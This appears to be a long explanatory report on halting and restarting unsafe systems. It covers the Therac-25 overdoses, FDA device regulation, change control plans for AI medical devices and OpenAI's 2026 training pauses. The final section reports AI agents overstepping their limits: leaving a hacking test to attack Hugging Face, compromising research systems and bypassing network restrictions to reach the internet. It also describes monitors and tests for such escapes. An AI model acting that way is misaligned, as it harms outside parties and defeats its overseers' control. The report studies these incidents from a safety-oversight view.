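On 26 July 1985 a woman came to the Hamilton clinic for her 24th treatment. The machine shut down after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P, and the same thing happened. After the fifth shutdown the machine suspended treatment. A hospital technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day. When the woman returned three days later with burning and swelling in her hip, the clinic took the machine out of service. An AECL technician later estimated her dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

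AECL could not reproduce the fault. Its engineers suspected one of three small switches that sensed the turntable's position, so they wired in the errors they thought had caused the accident. According to Leveson and Turner, they found that one failed switch could give the computer an ambiguous position, and that a locking pin could engage when the turntable was well out of place. AECL changed the design to tolerate any single switch failure. The repairs were worthwhile, but engineers who examine a complicated machine closely will usually find something to improve, whether or not it caused the accident.

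AECL then told hospitals that the new design was safer "by at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Even a perfect repair of the switches would have removed only the risk they caused. For the claim to be true, everything else, including all the software, must have caused no more than 0.001% of the machine's total overdose risk before the repair.

AECL was nowhere near that certain. It admitted in its final report to the FDA that it could not "be firm on the exact cause". If it had been 90% sure that the switches were the whole problem, and had thought there was a 10% chance that they had nothing to do with it, a perfect repair would have reduced the expected risk to a tenth of the old risk.

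In December 1985 a patient at Yakima developed striped burns on her hip, and the staff considered explanations as remote as the wires in her heating pad. They wrote to AECL, which replied that no malfunction could have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later explained that the staff had not suspected an overdose because they believed AECL had just improved the machine's safety by five orders of magnitude.

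Canada's radiation regulator had meanwhile asked for two changes that would have helped whatever the cause was. It wanted dose errors to end the treatment, so that operators could not press P to continue, and a separate sensor to check the turntable. AECL did not install the sensor, and instead of ending treatment after a dose error, it reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three.

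### Four days at Tyler

On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and turned on the beam. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that it had delivered far too little radiation, so she pressed P to proceed. The patient, who had felt something like an electric shock, was getting up from the table when the second burst hit him. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

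The hospital shut the machine down for testing the next day. Two AECL engineers spent a day on it but could not reproduce the malfunction, and one reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. They suggested an electrical problem, but an independent firm found none. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, checked the calibration and found nothing wrong. As Leveson and Turner recount, the machine went back into service on 7 April. On 11 April, the same operator made the same correction, and the machine gave another patient a fatal overdose and displayed the same message.

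None of the criteria for restarting the machine addressed the cause of the accident. The tests showed that it was correctly calibrated and electrically sound, but a machine with this software fault would pass both checks. Before restarting it, the hospital needed an explanation of Malfunction 54, or a device that would cut off the beam if the malfunction happened again.

After the second overdose, Hager took the machine out of service at once and worked with the operator until they could produce the malfunction at will by typing quickly. AECL failed to reproduce it the next day until Hager explained how fast the engineers had to type.

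### Two faults in the software

Once the operator had filled in the prescription, the software spent about eight seconds setting the machine's magnets. It was supposed to check for corrections throughout that time but stopped after the first part. If the operator changed X-rays to electrons later in those eight seconds, the screen showed the correction and another part of the program turned the turntable to match. The beam settings stayed as they were for X-rays, and no part of the program checked whether they matched the turntable's position.

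Operators who typed slowly never triggered the fault. The older Therac-20 had the same fault, but its hardware blocked the beam. On a Therac-20 at a radiation therapy school in Chicago, the fault had been blowing fuses whenever new students experimented with the keyboard. Nobody traced the blown fuses to the software until after the Tyler accidents.

A fault in a software counter caused the 1987 Yakima overdose. While the machine prepared for a treatment, the software ran a set-up routine several hundred times and added one to the counter on each pass. Another part of the program checked the turntable's position only when the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" at that moment, with the mirror still in the beam's path. The patient should have received 86 rads and may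 have received 8,000 to 10,000.

This fault would have been hard to find by testing. If each press of the button lands on a random pass, it has a 1 in 256 chance of hitting the fault. An engineer who tries 20 times has a 92% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and needs about 770 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the fault once. (A test passed after many attempts is also weak evidence, for the reason given in "Serial gates and parallel checks".) An FDA official thought the same fault had probably caused the Hamilton accident. If so, AECL could conclude very little about the software from its failure to reproduce the fault in 1985.

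### The FDA and the corrective action plan

The FDA declared the Therac-25 defective on 2 May 1986 and required a *corrective action plan*, a list of repairs subject to the agency's approval. It also made AECL write to its customers again, because the first letter had told them to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape over the contacts without describing the defect or the danger.

| AECL's submission | The FDA's reply |
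|---|---|
| 13 June 1986: six changes | 23 July: the direction is right, but send a test plan, records of how the software was developed, and details of how the changes affect other parts of it |
| 26 September: documents on the software, no test plan | 30 October: describe the accident in detail and answer many specific questions |
| 12 November, revision 1: twelve more software items and a test plan | 11 December: make all dose faults suspend treatment, give operators better warnings, check that copies of the software are exact, and repeat rigorous tests after every later change |
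| 22 December, revision 2: accepts the main points | 10 February 1987, after the second Yakima accident: add a hardware interlock on the turntable, correct three more software problems, and tell customers to stop routine use |
| 5 March, revision 3: adds a turntable interlock and a repair for the Yakima fault | 9 April: correct the circuit description, which confuses high and low signals, and justify the reliability of the new position sensor |
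| 1 May, revision 4: responds to the FDA and to users | 26 May: approved, subject to final test results, an independent safety analysis, a draft manual for customers and completion by 30 June |
| 21 July, revision 5: the final plan | The FDA had already approved it verbally, and the halt lasted until August |

The FDA asked good questions, which led AECL to admit that it had no single test plan for the software. But hospitals kept using the unrepaired machines while the agency and the company exchanged letters, with only a disabled key as protection. The second Yakima accident came 260 days after the FDA had declared the machine defective. AECL's quality manager said that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the accident if the company had installed them by then. A strict review of a repair protects people only if the unrepaired product is out of use in the meantime, because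 each round of questions delays the repair.

In February 1987, the FDA asked AECL to recommend that customers stop routine treatment with the Therac-25, and Canada did the same. The FDA made a request because it could not yet order a recall, a power Congress gave it in 1990. In an internal memo quoted by Leveson and Turner, an FDA director doubted that the agency could ever find all the ways the software might fail.

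The final plan therefore relied on more than software repairs. AECL added the turntable sensor that Canada had wanted since 1985 and a circuit, independent of the computer, that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. Any interruption related to the dose now suspended treatment. Nobody ever established the causes of the first three overdoses, but the new circuit would shut off the beam whatever the fault. That made it defensible to restart without knowing every cause. When the Tyler hospital restarted its machine in April 1986, it did not know the cause and had no such circuit.

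Some work remained unfinished even after this restart. In June 1987, AECL sent test results that appeared to show that the repair for the Tyler fault did not work. The company said a technician had filled in the form incorrectly, and it promised to repeat the test. Its new safety analysis identified four hazardous subsystems that revision 4 had not covered. AECL issued the final report in November 1988, about 15 months after the halt ended, and expected to finish the hardware changes by mid-1989.

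### What a device maker must record today

In the 1980s, American hospitals did not have to report accidents like these. Leveson and Turner cite a government study that found the FDA heard of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Congress required hospitals to report from 1990, and the FDA added design controls in 1997.

The FDA's current quality rule for medical device companies took effect on 2 February 2026. It adopts ISO 13485, the international standard for how these companies manage quality, and now specifically requires risk management, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), which contains the rule's text, adds requirements for certain records. Separate rules cover reports to the FDA.

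| Record | What it must contain |
|---|---|
| Design review | The design under review, the participants, the date, the results and any action needed |
| Nonconforming product | The fault, the evaluation and any investigation, what the company did and why |
| Acceptance of a product despite a fault | The acceptance, with its justification, and who authorised it |
| Corrective or preventive action | The results of any investigation and the action taken |
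| Complaint that the company must report or investigate | The device and its identifier, the date received, the complainant's name and contact details, the nature and details of the complaint, any correction and any reply |
| Servicing | The device and its identifier, the date, who did the work, what they did, and any test or inspection data |
| Report of a death, serious injury or malfunction | What happened to the patient, the device, who reported it and the company's evaluation |
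| Report of a correction or removal | The devices affected, the event behind the action, what the company did, any related injuries and who received the devices |

Under ISO 13485, a company that finds a faulty product before delivery must keep it from reaching customers by accident. It can then remove the fault, bar the product from its intended use or accept it under a *concession*, the standard's word for a waiver. After rework, the product has to meet the acceptance criteria. For corrective action the company must determine the cause, confirm that the remedy does not make the device less safe, and later check that it worked. The FDA had to ask AECL for much of this by letter. (Makers of devices that use AI can agree some changes with the FDA in advance, the subject of "Medical devices that use AI, and tests agreed before an update".)

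Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. They have five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. If they repair or withdraw devices to reduce a risk to health, they must report this within ten working days.

Still's phone call from Marietta would probably count as a complaint today, so AECL would have had to evaluate it and keep a record. But a company need not investigate a complaint if it has already investigated a similar one and records why that is enough. AECL had wrongly blamed a switch at Hamilton, and it could have cited that investigation to close the complaint from Yakima without a new one.

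Design review requirements have also become less strict in one respect. The previous rule required a reviewer with no direct responsibility for the stage under review, whereas ISO 13485 asks for "other specialist personnel". A careful company will still include an independent reviewer. AECL's quality manager said two outside experts had reviewed the Therac-25 software, but he couldn't name them.

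### The Alaris pump, 2020 to 2023

Infusion pumps deliver drugs and fluids into a patient's veins at a set rate. In February 2020 the American company Becton Dickinson (BD) paused US shipments of its Alaris pumps and recalled those already in hospitals. Software errors could interrupt or delay an infusion, or deliver the wrong amount. The FDA's recall notice covered about 774,000 devices and reported 55 injuries and one death. The FDA classified the recall as Class I, the most serious category, as it had done with the Therac-25 in 1987.

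BD had planned to correct the software and carry on selling, but after talks with the FDA it concluded that it needed a new *510(k) clearance* before resuming normal sales. This clearance is the FDA's decision that a device is as safe and effective as one already legally on the market. The Therac-25 passed the same kind of check before it went on sale, but the FDA now asks for far more evidence. Its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps recommends that companies submit a safety case.

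BD applied in April 2021, and the FDA cleared the updated pump on 21 July 2023, 27 months later and nearly three and a half years after the hold began. BD could then sell the pump normally again and start updating or replacing those in hospitals. In December 2024 it agreed to pay $175 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors about the pump's problems.

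The hold applied only to shipments, so hospitals kept using recalled pumps with extra instructions. BD could also supply hospitals that documented a medical necessity. These were large exceptions, but the pandemic reached American hospitals within weeks of the hold, when a patient without a pump was in more danger than one with a flawed pump. The Therac-25 was also used with known faults and instructions for avoiding them, between May 1986 and February 1987. Continued use is easier to justify for infusion pumps because hospitals can't do without them, whereas many Therac-25 patients could have gone to another machine.

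### Patients who go without

The harm done by shutting down a radiotherapy machine is hard to see, because malfunction reports don't cover patients whose treatment is delayed. A 2020 review in the *BMJ* by Hanna and colleagues provides a rough measure. They estimated that each four-week delay in radiotherapy for head and neck cancer is associated with a 9% higher rate of death. For a patient who would otherwise have a 40% chance of dying, that would correspond to a chance of about 43%.

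The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients before its first overdose and soon had a second, so perhaps 0.4% of its patients were overdosed. On these figures, a head and neck patient who could not be treated elsewhere would have been safer on the faulty machine than waiting a month. The comparison is crude, because patients whose treatment starts late may differ in other ways and the clinic's rate comes from only two accidents. Still, it suggests that the right length for a halt depends heavily on whether there is another machine nearby, something the faulty machine's manufacturer is poorly placed to judge.

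The FDA allowed for this in its 1987 letter, which let hospitals treat a patient whose need outweighed the risk, provided they used extreme caution. Philips made a similar distinction in June 2021, when it recalled millions of breathing machines because their soundproofing foam could break down and patients might inhale it. It told people who used the machines for sleep apnoea to stop and consult a doctor, but told those on life-sustaining ventilators not to stop until they had consulted one.

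The current rules also take shortages into account. FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026) tells staff to weigh benefits against risks in enforcement decisions, and refers them to guidance that covers whether a device will remain available. The agency can exempt a manufacturer from parts of the quality rule if patients need the device and could not otherwise get enough of it. The exemption ends when patients no longer need the device or the shortage is over.

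## Medical devices that use AI, and tests agreed before an update

In December 1986 the FDA told the maker of the Therac-25 to repeat rigorous tests after every later change to the machine. Changes can be routine for a device that uses AI. Its software contains a model that learned from examples, such as thousands of labelled chest scans, and the company can often improve the model by retraining it on newer or more varied examples. Retraining can also make the model worse, perhaps only for some patients, and nobody can tell by reading the code whether the model has improved.

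American law generally requires a new application before a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the system evaluates a device at one point in time, on the assumption that it will stay largely the same. A company that retrained its model every three months might therefore need four reviews a year.

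Most companies avoid this by not updating the model. But hospitals buy new scanners and their mix of patients changes, so a model that is never updated can slowly become less accurate. If the gate is too expensive to pass, the worse version can stay in use.

The FDA lets a company submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes to a device and the tests they must pass. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the company can then make those changes without applying again. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. As at Vogtle, the regulator agrees the acceptance criteria years in advance, but here it does not check the test results before the company makes a change.

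### What goes into a plan

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which the FDA (2025) kept when it reissued the guidance in August. The guidance is advice, so a company may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, how often to expect updates, and whether all devices will get the same version. The FDA wants a short list of changes, each specific enough to test.
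- The *modification protocol* explains how the company will make, test and release each change.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The protocol is the longest part and covers four subjects.

| Subject | What the company commits to in advance | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Where new cases come from, how experts decide the correct diagnosis, and how test cases stay hidden from developers | The model is tested on cases it has already learned |
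| Retraining | What triggers it, and which parts of the model may change | A small update turns into a redesign |
| Performance tests | Study design, measures, acceptance criteria and statistical methods | The company picks a pass mark after seeing the result |
| Update procedure | How the software reaches users, what they are told, how the company monitors it, and any plan for going back to the old version | Doctors misread the new output, or a bad update stays in use |

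The FDA also wants each new version compared with both the original device and the version just before it. Suppose a company accepts a loss of up to three percentage points per update and compares each version only with the previous one. Five updates could then lower the share of cases the device finds from 90% to 75%, and each would pass. If the company also compared each version with the original, the second update would fail because the total loss would be six points.

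### One update, from plan to release

Fibresolve is software that reads chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish it from more than 200 other lung diseases, sometimes by surgical biopsy. The FDA authorised the device in 2024, together with a change control plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the device's maker, IMVARIA, describe the first update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*.

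Version 1 used only the scan. For version 2, the company added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath). The device combines the two models' results. If any of the extra information is missing, it uses version 1.

The plan required version 2 to meet the same minimum standards as version 1 for *sensitivity* (the share of people with the disease whom the device flags) and *specificity* (the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag). Version 2 also had to be *non-inferior* to version 1, meaning that the data had to rule out a loss of more than ten percentage points on either measure. The company ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

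| Measure | Minimum | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed, so the company could release it without a new application. The gain was small. Version 2 found 37 of the 83 cases, up from 34, and raised 26 false alarms, down from 29. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and the published percentages imply that version 2 was right on eight of them. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 11% of the time. The test therefore shows that version 2 is not much worse than version 1, which is all the plan required, but not that it is better.

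Comparing a new version with an old one cannot reveal a weakness they share. Among patients whose lungs still worked fairly well, both versions had a sensitivity of 11.8%, so each missed nearly nine in ten cases. The update did not make results worse for these patients, but they have early disease and are the ones doctors would most like to find.

Data from the same 300 patients had also supported the authorisation of version 1. Testing both versions on the same people keeps differences between patient groups from affecting the comparison. But a company that keeps using one test set gradually learns which changes raise the score on it, and the FDA asks companies how they will prevent this. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their test was not a new, independent validation.

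Non-inferiority is even harder to show in small subgroups. The plan called for checking it in subgroups for version 2, but the published subgroup results are only exploratory. For example, only eight patients with no record of forced vital capacity had the disease. A different result for one of them would change the sensitivity in that group by 12.5 percentage points, which is more than the permitted loss.

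### When the average passes and a subgroup fails

Fibresolve's update passed, so this example of a failure uses an invented device. Suppose a company retrains a model that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays and tests the new version on 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a collapsed lung. Forty of those 200 were X-rayed with a portable machine, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move.

| Measure | Old version | New version | Criterion | Result |
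|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 200 cases | 85% | 88% | At least 85% | Pass |
| Specificity, 800 patients without the condition | 90% | 91% | At least 88% | Pass |
| Sensitivity, 160 cases on fixed machines | 85% | 94% | No more than 5 points below the old version | Pass |
| Sensitivity, 40 cases on portable machines | 85% | 65% | No more than 5 points below the old version | Fail |

The new version finds six more cases overall but misses eight more among the sickest patients. It would pass under a plan that sets criteria only for average performance.

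Under the FDA's guidance, the company should promise in its protocol to record such a failure and not to release the change unless it resolves the failure. It may test again only if a root-cause analysis shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan itself. For example, if a file converter had garbled the portable X-rays during the test, the company could repair the converter and repeat the test. But if the training data contained too few portable X-rays, the failure would come from the company's own method, and the company could not release the update.

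This is a better rule than a free retry, for the reasons given under "False stops and second attempts". Its weakness is that the company decides what caused the failure. The company could also train ten models, test them all on the same patients and release whichever passed, so a bad model could pass by luck, as it could with repeated retries. The FDA asks companies how often they expect to run the test, but its guidance doesn't limit the number of attempts.

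### Changes that need a new application

The FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices, including these four.

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside an agreed margin | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Software for examining skin lesions | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the specification | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
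| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference from the one in the protocol |
| Software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and more types of X-ray machine | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

A company can update its device without a new application if it foresaw the change and followed its agreed method. In the feeding-tube example, the new detector of collapsed lungs is as accurate as the old function, but it still needs an application because nobody had agreed in advance how accurate it should be or on which patients to test it.

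A company also generally has to apply again to amend the plan, so it cannot lower a criterion on its own after its model fails to meet it. If the company departs from the plan and sells the changed device, the device will generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

For changes within the plan, the company keeps the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, following the quality rules described in "The Therac-25, restarted before the cause was known". It should update the device's labelling and tell users what has changed. If it later applies for another change, it should summarise the updates already made, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate.

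When a company seeks 510(k) clearance based on a device that has a plan, it must compare its product with the version from before the planned changes. An update made under the plan therefore can't become the standard for another company's product until the FDA has examined and cleared it in a later application.

### Few plans and thin evidence

Most manufacturers of AI devices do not use these plans. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes research by Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues, who examined devices from 2023 to 2025 and called the low use a "missed opportunity". IntuitionLabs, a commercial vendor, repeats a consultancy's rough estimate that 10.2% of new AI clearances included a plan by 2025.

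One likely reason is that a company has to foresee its changes when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an analysis of a European proposal to introduce similar plans, objects that developers of innovative AI often can't do this. The objection is fair, but without this requirement regulators would have to approve changes that nobody has described. A plan suits a company that expects to repeat the same kind of retraining, and a company with a new idea can still apply in the ordinary way.

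The devices often reach the market with little public evidence. IntuitionLabs summarises a review of 691 cleared devices, of which 1.6% cited a randomised trial and fewer than 1% reported patients' health outcomes. Another study, of 1,016 authorisations, found that many submissions gave little detail about the training data or the type of algorithm.

The lack of randomised trials is a less serious problem than the missing details about patients. For software that moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list, a study of accuracy on past scans provides much of the evidence needed, and a trial for every update would bring back the delay that the plans were meant to remove. But without details about the patients, a hospital can't judge whether the device was tested on people like its own patients. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the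 performance required.

About 40 of the 691 devices (5.8%) were later recalled, mostly because of software faults. Only about 5% of AI devices had any report of an adverse event, according to the same vendor's account of recent studies. These figures are weak reassurance, because the reporting system can't be relied on to detect when a model gets worse. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after its release, points out that gradual decline does not count as a reportable event, so the FDA's database cannot capture it. Suppose a clinic sees 50 patients a year with some disease, and the device's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. The device will miss ten patients a year instead of five, but each miss will look like the errors it already made. Only someone who compares the device's results with the final diagnoses over many months will see the change.

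By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices. If a company has a plan for updates, the agency expects it to monitor its devices and asks how it will track wrong diagnoses that don't count as adverse events.

### Who checks the company's tests

When a company updates a device under a plan, it collects the data, trains the model, runs the test and decides whether the model passed. The FDA doesn't have to review the result before the updated device is used on patients, whereas at Vogtle the NRC reviewed the operator's account of every item before fuel loading.

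The arrangement is defensible because the FDA reviews the choice of test beforehand, which is the hardest thing to trust a company with. The test cases should generally come from different hospitals than the training cases. The company also has to keep records, and it takes a serious legal risk if it departs from the plan.

These safeguards work better against deliberate rule-breaking than against honest mistakes. For example, when the company and the FDA agree the plan, both can overlook that the test set lacks the patients for whom the model does badly. For high-risk devices, it would help if an independent laboratory also tested the model on cases the company has not seen. This would take time, but much less than a full application, because the criteria would already exist.

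### Language models and the FDA's next step

A plan works when a company can list its changes and test each one, which is hard to do with general-purpose language models. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (2026) explains that users can phrase the same question in many ways and get different answers, and that the device's maker often relies on a model from another company, which may update it after the device is on sale. The maker then faces a change that it did not plan and may not be able to examine.

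A device maker could insist on a fixed version of the model and test every replacement before switching. That would restore the gate, at least until the supplier withdrew the old version and the maker had to choose between an untested model and none. (Proposals to license the companies that train such models come up in "What carries over to AI deployment".)

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images. It outlines a way to judge risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The announcement, FDA (2026), also describes a "competency assessment" inspired by the training of doctors. The device would first undergo benchmark tests outside patient care. The company would then confirm the results in clinical conditions, which could involve trying the device on old patient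 records or running it in a hospital without letting its answers affect care.

No medical school tests a student on every case they might meet. Examiners can rely on long experience that a doctor who handles difficult cases well will rarely fail at an easy one, but nobody can yet assume the same of a language model. The clinical stage therefore matters more for a model than for a newly qualified doctor, and monitoring after release probably does too.

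The FDA's discussion paper is not guidance and imposes no new requirements. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) argues that the approach would require dramatic changes to how the FDA reviews devices, and almost certainly new legislation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part view of risk but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. When comments closed on 19 October, the FDA was on track for more than 500, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

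The head of the FDA's digital health centre, Rick Abramson, has said the goal is "formal policy guidance", both on generative AI generally and on narrower topics. The agency is already working with developers. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that in 2026 it gave "Breakthrough" status to at least two products that draft radiology reports from chest X-rays, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. That status is meant to speed up development and review but does not allow a company to sell the device. A radiologist would review the drafts from both products.

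## How OpenAI stopped and restarted training in 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, trains models that increasingly work as *agents*, carrying out long tasks by writing code and using other software. It trains and tests them in *sandboxes*, isolated computing environments meant to keep an agent off the internet and away from other systems.

A badly retrained model in a medical device can't hurt a patient until a hospital installs the update, so the device's maker can put the safety gate before installation. An AI agent can do damage earlier, while its developer is still training or testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test and attacked another company. OpenAI stopped part of its work in response, stopped more in September, and then cancelled a model it had planned to release in October.

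| Halt | What stopped | What continued | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| From July, after the attack | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Runs moved to a more limited way of executing code | Each workload meets new security controls |
| Two weeks, over by 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Work on securing the research systems | Stronger sandboxes and wider monitoring |
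| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | New safety and security requirements are in place |
| From 7 August | Work on the Astra model that fell short of stricter controls | Astra work that met them | The work moves to more secure systems |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Work on less capable models | The network gap is closed, and OpenAI has tested the system further |
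| Reported 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Research on the same base model | None, because OpenAI cancelled the release |

OpenAI itself judged whether it had met each of these conditions.

### The July attack and the first pause

Agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part.

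*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees had emailed executives months earlier to say that the company was not properly monitoring new models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures. They are anonymous, but the reporters saw the emails. If their account is accurate, OpenAI had something close to a deficiency report but no rule requiring anyone to act on it before testing continued.

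OpenAI began its shutdown on 20 July. Gear Live (2026) reports that the company switched off a service used for training because agents had also compromised its own research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company more broadly paused research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, then decided workload by workload what could resume.

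OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced the pause on 18 August, after the pause had ended, and gave no dates for it. During those two weeks, OpenAI strengthened its research systems and *red-teamed* them, meaning it deliberately attacked them to find weaknesses.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before July, it had monitored the uses it considered riskiest, but not every training run or test in which a model could use tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Simple detectors run continuously and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.

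If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An unclear alarm therefore stops the work, which is the right default. On the Therac-25, by contrast, an operator could press P to continue without explaining the alarm.

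### Astra and the Critical threshold

The next halt, in August, was different because OpenAI stopped work over what a model could do, before that model had attacked anyone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for dangerous capabilities, *High* and *Critical*. The company does not deploy a model that reaches *High* until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. If a model reaches *Critical* during development, the company must also have enough safeguards at that stage, whether or not it plans to release the model.

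For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal.

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of its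 hacking ability.

OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra was Critical. The FAA expects similar caution from suppliers who can't tell how serious a software fault is. It makes sense for Astra because a wrong "Critical" costs some weeks of work, while a wrong "High" leaves a dangerous model in a weak sandbox. On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI was moving its safety and alignment work to the new systems first, so that the halt would not delay the research needed to end it. (*Alignment* is the work of making a model behave as its developers intend.)

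OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke through both.

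The threshold can't protect all of a training run, because OpenAI can measure a capability only in a model that already has it. Some of Astra's training must therefore have taken place under the controls for a less dangerous model. A gate that protects the training itself has to come before the run and rely on a forecast of the model's capabilities. OpenAI has since moved toward such a gate.

### The restart of 28 August

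OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold after the two-week pause ended. On 18 August the company said it was using smaller runs to study the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment" before going ahead. Ten days later it restarted the run under new safety and security requirements, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

Under the framework, a group of OpenAI managers called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI did not publish what result would have kept the large run on hold. Before the FAA lifted its order grounding the 737 MAX, it at least published its list of changes and asked for comments.

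The best published evidence from this period concerns Astra. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the July attack and placed tempting targets around them, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried. OpenAI had used a similar method earlier in the year after incidents with a model built for long tasks, when it paused internal use of that model and turned the failures it had seen into new tests.

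Repeating the failed test is the right way to check a repair, and the drop from 56% to zero is large. But OpenAI did not say how many tests it had run. If Astra made no attempts in 100 tests, its true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 36 agents in a group of 1,200. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, and OpenAI now recommends that developers track this possibility.

OpenAI also tested its July safeguards in retrospect and believes that those on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, its public products had stronger safeguards than its own research, where the models were newer and it knew less about them.

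### The September halt

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent in training reached a public chatbot on the live internet. The agent was supposed to identify who wrote a blog post using only stored copies of web pages. When its searches returned nothing useful, it accessed the internet through a gap in the network restrictions.

News reports disagree about the date of the incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a news agency story, gives 2 September. OpenAI's incident report, as quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions, pauses training*, supports 20 September, and so does its November account, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, wrote on 26 September that the escape had happened "just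 last weekend", and 20 September was a Sunday. The 2 September date is probably a typing error for 20 September.

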